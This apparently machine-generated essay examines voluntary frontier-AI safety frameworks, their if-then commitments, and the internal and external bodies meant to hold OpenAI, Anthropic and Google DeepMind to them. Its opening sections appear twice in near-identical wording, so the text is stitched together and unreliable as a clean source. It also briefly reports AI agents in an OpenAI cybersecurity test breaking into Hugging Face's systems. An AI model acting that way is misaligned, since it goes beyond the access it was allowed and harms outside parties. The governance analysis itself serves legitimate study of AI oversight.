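# Voluntary AI safety frameworks without an external enforcer, and what follows when competitors do not match them

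## What a safety framework promises, and what enforcement would require

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether it has complied, and can change the text.

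OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The bar is high, and most frameworks therefore cover a short list of dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by international experts, lists the usual ones as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and models that can act autonomously at an advanced level. A minority of companies add other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

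### What is in a framework

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. That level is called a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises to have security controls and protections against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches this threshold.

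OpenAI calls that level High. The next level up is Critical, which in biology includes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At this level, the company requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Other companies' frameworks contain the same parts in different proportions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring elements.

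| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
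| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their policies, and eight wrote down when they would stop development. The count of eight is out of date because METR used an older version of Anthropic's policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Companies counted as making the same commitment may also be promising different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test and the threshold, and whether their strongest measure is pausing development or deleting the model's weights.

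The important decisions are made in the internal review that links a threshold to a safeguard. At OpenAI, automated tests produce a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

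Anthropic has moved away from specifying safeguards in advance because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its models. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain its reasoning, including whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

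OpenAI first applied its Critical level in the summer of 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had, among other things, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

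The commitment contributed to a real sacrifice by OpenAI, which delayed parts of the model's development and put stricter controls on the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down, an incident in which AI agents running one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged for itself that they were good enough, although it promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organizations in testing. Whether pausing some of the work and continuing the rest satisfied the instruction to "halt further development" depends on whether OpenAI had by then specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework also leaves OpenAI to decide.

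### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. The commitments were general and did not specify what a company would do if the test results were bad.

METR supplied that part later in the year by proposing to tie safeguards to measured capabilities. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks before the next summit,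 in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed afterward.

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had a framework when METR counted in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. An autumn update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also put the number at twelve or more, over twice the number at the start of the year. The Seoul promise alone was not enough to make the other eight signatories do the same. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six that had produced no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The Seoul commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline, and the companies that missed it faced none.

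OpenAI said it wrote its framework to have a guide for recognizing dangerous capabilities, and a plan for responding to them, well before any model had them. Anthropic wanted its policy to set an example that other companies could copy. It also credits the policy with acting as a "forcing function", a public goal that gets its teams to do work they might otherwise put off.

The if-then form was also attractive because people in the field could agree to a conditional promise without settling their wide disagreement about when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Someone who thinks a threshold is decades away gives up almost nothing by promising to stop there. This is also the form's weakness, because a company can make the promise easily and only later face the hard part, which is holding back a valuable new model that it has built and wants to release.

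Outsiders who have graded the frameworks are mostly unimpressed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. I would not put too much weight on the absolute numbers, since aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades and under regulators.

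## What a safety framework promises, and what enforcement would require

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the text.

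OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the bar for severe harm is so high, most frameworks deal with a short list of dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists the usual ones as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomous behavior by models. A minority of companies add other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

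### What is in a framework

The basic unit of a safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated, stronger safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises to have security controls and protections against misuse in place before it releases such a model.

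OpenAI calls that level High. The level above it is Critical, which in biology includes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At the Critical level, the company requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Other companies' frameworks use the same parts in different proportions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring elements.

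| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
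| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their policies, but only eight wrote down when they would stop development. METR's count of eight is out of date because it used an older version of Anthropic's policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Companies whose policies share an element may still promise different things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test and the threshold, and whether their strongest measure is pausing development or deleting the model's weights.

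Under a safety framework, the important decisions happen in the reports and reviews that connect a threshold to its safeguards. At OpenAI, the results of automated tests go into a Capabilities Report, which is sent to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. A separate Safeguards Report covers how the harm could occur, the protections against each possibility, and the remaining risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

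Anthropic has stopped specifying future safeguards because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its models. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains its own reasoning, including whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

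In 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time, to an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and concluded that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. Astra had, among other things, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

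The commitment had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and put stricter controls on the rest. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for the delay, an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into outside systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough, though it promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organizations in testing. Whether pausing some of the work and continuing the rest satisfied the instruction to "halt further development" depends on whether OpenAI had by then specified safeguards of a Critical standard, which the framework also leaves OpenAI to decide.

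### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. These commitments were general and left open what a company would do if a model did badly on a test.

METR supplied that part later in the year by proposing to tie safeguards to measured capabilities. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris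 in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

Twelve of those twenty had a framework when METR counted in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* also put the number at twelve or more, and said it had more than doubled within the year. The Seoul commitments contain no penalty for missing the date, and METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had produced no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

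OpenAI said it wrote its safety framework to have a guide for recognizing dangerous capabilities, and a plan for responding to them, well before any model had them. Anthropic wanted its policy to set an example that other companies could draw on. It also credits the policy with working as a "forcing function", a public goal that gets teams inside the company to do work they might otherwise put off.

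The if-then form was also attractive because people in the field disagreed widely about when dangerous capabilities would arrive, and they could make a conditional promise without settling that question. Someone who thinks a threshold is decades away gives up almost nothing by promising to stop there. But this is also the form's weakness, because a promise that is easy to make becomes hard to keep just when the company has a valuable new model and wants to release it.

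Outside evaluators have mostly given the frameworks poor marks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores call for some caution because aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades and under regulators, and because the study graded what companies had written rather than what they do. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is similarly critical of the fuller frameworks that five large developers have since published. It credits the companies with the extra detail but concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth", in part because some lack genuinely independent audits or a clear account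 of who makes decisions.

### Voluntary, self-certified, unenforced

Critics often use "voluntary" to cover three properties of the frameworks, any of which can hold without the others. A policy is voluntary if no one had to adopt it, self-certified if the company itself judges whether it has complied, and unenforced if no outsider can impose a consequence for a breach.

Self-certification can be mandatory and enforced. American carmakers, for instance, certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no government inspector approves a new model before it goes on sale. But the standards are law, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test the cars, order a recall and seek fines.

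Kosher certification is voluntary but externally enforced. A food company chooses whether to apply, and if it does, an outside agency inspects its factory and lets it use the agency's trademark under license. The agency can withdraw the license if the company breaks the rules, and a company that goes on printing the mark after that can end up in court.

The British Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, is an example of oversight that lacks only enforcement. Departments cannot opt out or judge their own cases. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to tell women that their pension age was rising, and recommended compensation. That December the government accepted the finding and apologized, but declined to pay.

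Safety frameworks originally had all these properties at once, which is probably why people don't distinguish between them, but the properties have begun to separate. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to write and publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Having a framework is therefore no longer optional for those companies, though what the state can do if they break it is a separate question. The law also does not cover everything the companies had already promised. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the broader document, which includes practices that go beyond the law and remain as voluntary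 as they were in 2023.

Some remedies would still leave developers without an external enforcer. A legislature can require every developer to publish a framework but let each one judge its own compliance. A company can also bring in an outside assessor and remain free to ignore the result.

### Five tests of an enforcer

An external enforcer is a body outside the company that can judge a breach and impose a consequence the company cannot refuse. Some writers call this role an enforcement node. Because a company could set up something that looks like an enforcer and still stay in charge, a real enforcer needs a rule the company cannot rewrite, evidence it does not select, a judgment it does not make, a consequence it cannot refuse, and a judge it cannot choose or dismiss. Removing any one of these while keeping the other four shows why it is necessary.

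Enforcement would require rules that the company cannot rewrite. Even if an independent inspector sees everything, decides alone and can block a release, a company that can edit the rules can change one it is about to break, and the inspector will correctly report no breach. Something milder has already happened. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. The next version of the policy set the limit at six months, so the same delay would no longer be a breach. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and its reason for the change, that a rushed test is a worse test, may well be a good one. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose the changes and its board approves them. Some changes have tightened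 the policy, but the same procedure can be used to loosen it.

**An enforcer would need evidence that the company does not select.** Otherwise, even an inspector with every other power could end up ruling on a file the company put together. This is a worse problem in AI than in most industries, because a test result depends on how hard the tester tried. Anthropic's review found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A low score can mean a weak model or a weak test, and an outsider who receives only the score cannot tell which. At OpenAI, third parties evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if the company decides that the deployment warrants it. Published scorecards can also rely on the company's word. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments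 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's answers to a survey.

Enforcement would require someone other than the company to judge whether it has breached its framework. Even with a fixed rule, open evidence and an automatic penalty, a company that judges its own compliance is penalized only if it finds itself in breach. It has plenty of room to avoid that finding, because the key terms need interpreting. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

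**An enforcer must be able to impose a consequence the company cannot refuse.** Without that power, it is only an ombudsman. In AI this weaker role is usually called external review, in which an outsider publishes an opinion on a company's evidence or conduct but cannot compel it to act. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers who see a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and may publish their disagreements. That is more than most companies offer, and a damning review could hurt Anthropic, but only if customers, employees or legislators chose to act on it. Anthropic could go ahead with the model in the meantime.

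Enforcement would require a judge the company cannot choose or dismiss. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could hire another. The agencies were separate companies with their own analysts, but they knew who was paying, and they gave top ratings to a great many securities that later failed. An AI developer that hires its own assessor creates a similar conflict of interest, even if the contract makes the assessor's ruling binding, because the assessor may want to be hired again. Anthropic bars organizations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing it, and wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But it still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its own governance structure.

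Aviation has a regulator that passes all five. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. On March 13, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered American airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX. Airworthiness rules are federal regulations, which Boeing can lobby over but cannot amend. The FAA relied on evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data, neither of which Boeing had selected, and the agency's acting head made the decision. Boeing recommended a suspension the same day, but the order did not depend on Boeing's agreement, and Boeing could not lift it. The order stayed in force for twenty months. Boeing also cannot replace the head of the FAA, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

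The tests establish only that someone outside the company has the power to stop it. As the same case shows, that enforcer can be slow, or too close to the industry it regulates. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. It let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and China's regulator grounded it two days before the FAA did.

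No company can give itself an external enforcer just by writing a policy. If it added a clause that handed every decision to an outside panel, it could remove that clause the next time it revised the document. Making the clause binding would require something beyond the framework, such as a statute or an enforceable contract. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its own policy, where it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

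## Who decides inside the company

When a framework has no external enforcer, people inside the company are still supposed to hold managers to it. They include safety officers, advisory committees, directors and, at Anthropic, the trustees of a separate trust. Their power depends on who appoints them, what they can see, what they can block and who can remove them. Following one model from its test results to its launch shows how most of these factors operate.

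### A release at Anthropic

If Anthropic trains a model far more capable than its last one and wants to sell access to it, the procedure is in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

Anthropic's specialists assess the model and draft a report on its risks. Colleagues then check the draft for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks outsiders it trusts for comments. None of these readers can stop the release, but their comments go with the report to the people who decide.

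Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a model's assessment and on the plans for developing or releasing it. The officer is an employee, and the first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were also co-founders of the company. Anthropic says the officer also interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. This leaves much of the checking to one colleague of the chief executive, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two.

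Whoever approves the report must then promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. This makes it harder for managers to hide an objection, because the directors and trustees will read it. But they read it after the decision, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their reaction before launching the model.

The full reports also aren't timed to model releases. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model released between reports only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model that Anthropic uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of a finding that its risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. The next full report then covers whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable. By then, Anthropic's researchers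 may have been working with the model for months.

Anthropic can argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If this argument, called marginal risk, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the only point in the procedure where either of them can block a model just by withholding consent. A veto is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting. But the policy doesn't assign the board or the trust to decide whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer present the same model as acceptably safe in its own right, their approval is enough.

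The board could also amend the policy to remove the trust's veto, even if the trustees objected, because it only has to consult the trust about amendments. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give advance notice.

Anthropic has both removed and added internal checks. In October 2024 it stopped asking the board to approve its tests in advance, saying that the best tests change too often. In April 2026 it let the trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

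### The trust and the founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to elect company directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes its original design. Five trustees would hold a special class of stock and manage the trust for a purpose, whereas most trusts serve named beneficiaries. The trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

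The trustees choose their own successors and, according to Anthropic (2026), own no equity in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four serving in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. All four are serious people with little reason to flatter Anthropic, but none of them made a career in AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. AI expertise matters here because trustees have to judge technical evidence when they read a Risk Report.

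The trust gained a board majority in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. It lost that majority within weeks, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had still not replaced him by October 7. The trust had three directors and the stockholders had three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. For more than four months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to, and the charter then in force let Anthropic's chief executive, whom the trustees oversaw, break ties.

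Anthropic left this gap open when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the directors elected by the trust make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The trust can also remove these directors.

The trust's other powers are harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block major decisions, under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. In the charter, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and supposed that trustees who objected would act through their directors. The agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops wrote. The difference between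 a veto and a right to notice would matter in an emergency, because trustees without a veto could not act alone and would have to persuade directors, who have their own legal duties to the company.

The seven co-founders have the most power over everything the trust does not control. Since the listing, a single share they hold jointly has carried 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. According to Lichtenberg, most of the founders have to agree on how to cast it, and if they can't, the share follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement. Public shareholders have the other 49.9% of the vote, so they cannot outvote founders who agree.

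Managers also have a say in who joins the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, found that Anthropic had used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, and both of its members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills.

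When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The concern then was mostly about outside investors. The listing has shifted it to insiders, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. If this reading is right, the people the trust oversees can dismantle it, although public investors cannot do so by themselves.

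### The same decision at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. These rules come from the 2025 Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework.

"Leadership" here means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. That person makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. Under the framework's first version, from 2023, leadership also appointed the advisory group's members to one-year terms. The group therefore advises the person it is supposed to check. It can warn in writing but cannot delay a launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so a warning that Altman ignored might at least become known inside the company.

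The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, is stronger. It can demand reports and information from management, and the full board can reverse a decision. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, when the company made it independent, gave it authority to delay releases and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Fortune (2026) reports that the committee holds a veto, and under terms OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general, it can halt a model's release.

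The Foundation has kept control of the business since a restructuring in October 2025 because it appoints all of the business's directors. But the two boards started with almost the same members, so the Foundation's directors had mostly appointed themselves, and the overseers were not clearly separate from the people they oversaw. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business, and Altman sat on both.

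There is also little public record to judge the committee by. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and that the advisory group, the committee and the board would fail to prevent it if they objected. That prediction predates the restructuring, which strengthened the committee's position on paper. But the prediction was about how people behave, and directors with a veto can still be reluctant to use it against a successful chief executive.

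OpenAI amends its framework the same way it approves a model, with the advisory group reviewing a proposed change and leadership deciding. Anthropic's managers need their board's approval before they can loosen the policy, while OpenAI's can loosen theirs without it, though their board can reverse the change afterward.

Google DeepMind has no body above it like the trust or the Foundation. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the important decisions go to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the company's own executives and scientists. Alphabet's board is above them, and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. A council that wanted to stop a model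 against the wishes of Alphabet's management could appeal only to Alphabet's directors.

### November 2023

The clearest test of a board's power came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, who was also a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the sixth director, as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

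Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. On the night of November 21, Altman and the board agreed that he would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

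The directors kept their legal authority throughout, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They gave way because using that authority would have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

The case is an imperfect test of safety frameworks, because OpenAI published its first one only the following month and the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, found that the directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that product safety concerns were not why the board removed him. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.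 If she is right, the directors could dismiss the chief executive but lacked the information they needed to supervise him.

Fortune describes a paper on the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, which concludes that boards meant to guard a company's mission hurt investors and set back the mission itself. Part of its argument is that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned about safety have left. Some of this is hindsight, and we can't know what OpenAI would have been like if the board had done nothing. The directors also won some concessions, as Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024. Still, the episode showed how quickly staff can undo the dismissal of an AI company's head.

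Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty. If they filled every board seat they control, their directors could dismiss Dario Amodei by a majority vote, but would then have to persuade the staff to carry on under someone else, quite possibly against the wishes of the other six founders. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in five days would have a formal vote at Anthropic, so its founders and employees would not need to threaten to leave.

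### Employees as a check

In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to protect their chief executive. Anthropic's policy is also meant to make use of employees who think management is wrong.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, they were all supposed to receive the full text. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Even so, a manager who wanted to publish a misleading summary would have to assume that someone with the full report might object.

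Employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, a director must be among the recipients, but the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect the person from retaliation and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" also notify the public.

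These procedures are good for catching someone who skips a required test or fails to send a report to the board, but they are much less useful against bad judgment. An engineer might think the chief executive has approved a weak safety argument. But that judgment belongs to the chief executive and the officer, so approving a weak argument is probably not a breach, and the engineer would have nothing to report through this channel.

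The engineer could speak publicly instead. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The need for such a promise became clear in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. Anthropic had also used such agreements with some departing employees, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

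A promise of this kind removes one penalty for speaking. Employees still have duties of confidentiality, the law only partly protects whistleblowers from them, and many employees own stock whose price could fall if their warnings were believed. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest in 2023. When the board dismissed Altman, the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. The employees who signed the letter demanding his return did not necessarily do so for money, and many plainly admired him. But people whose savings depend on a company may not reliably oppose its most profitable decisions.

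### How far these bodies constrain management

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can block | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its staff | The full risk assessment | A release, by refusing approval | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's board | The trust for most seats, stockholders for the rest | Risk Reports and internal comments, after approval | Policy changes, reports that rely on marginal risk, and other decisions through its authority over managers | The trust for its own directors, stockholders for the others |
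| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | The same reports, plus regular briefings | Reports that rely on marginal risk, and the choice of external reviewers | Trustees serve one-year terms; large majorities of stockholders may be able to change the trust |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Nothing | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Whatever it requires from management | The release of a model | The OpenAI Foundation's board |

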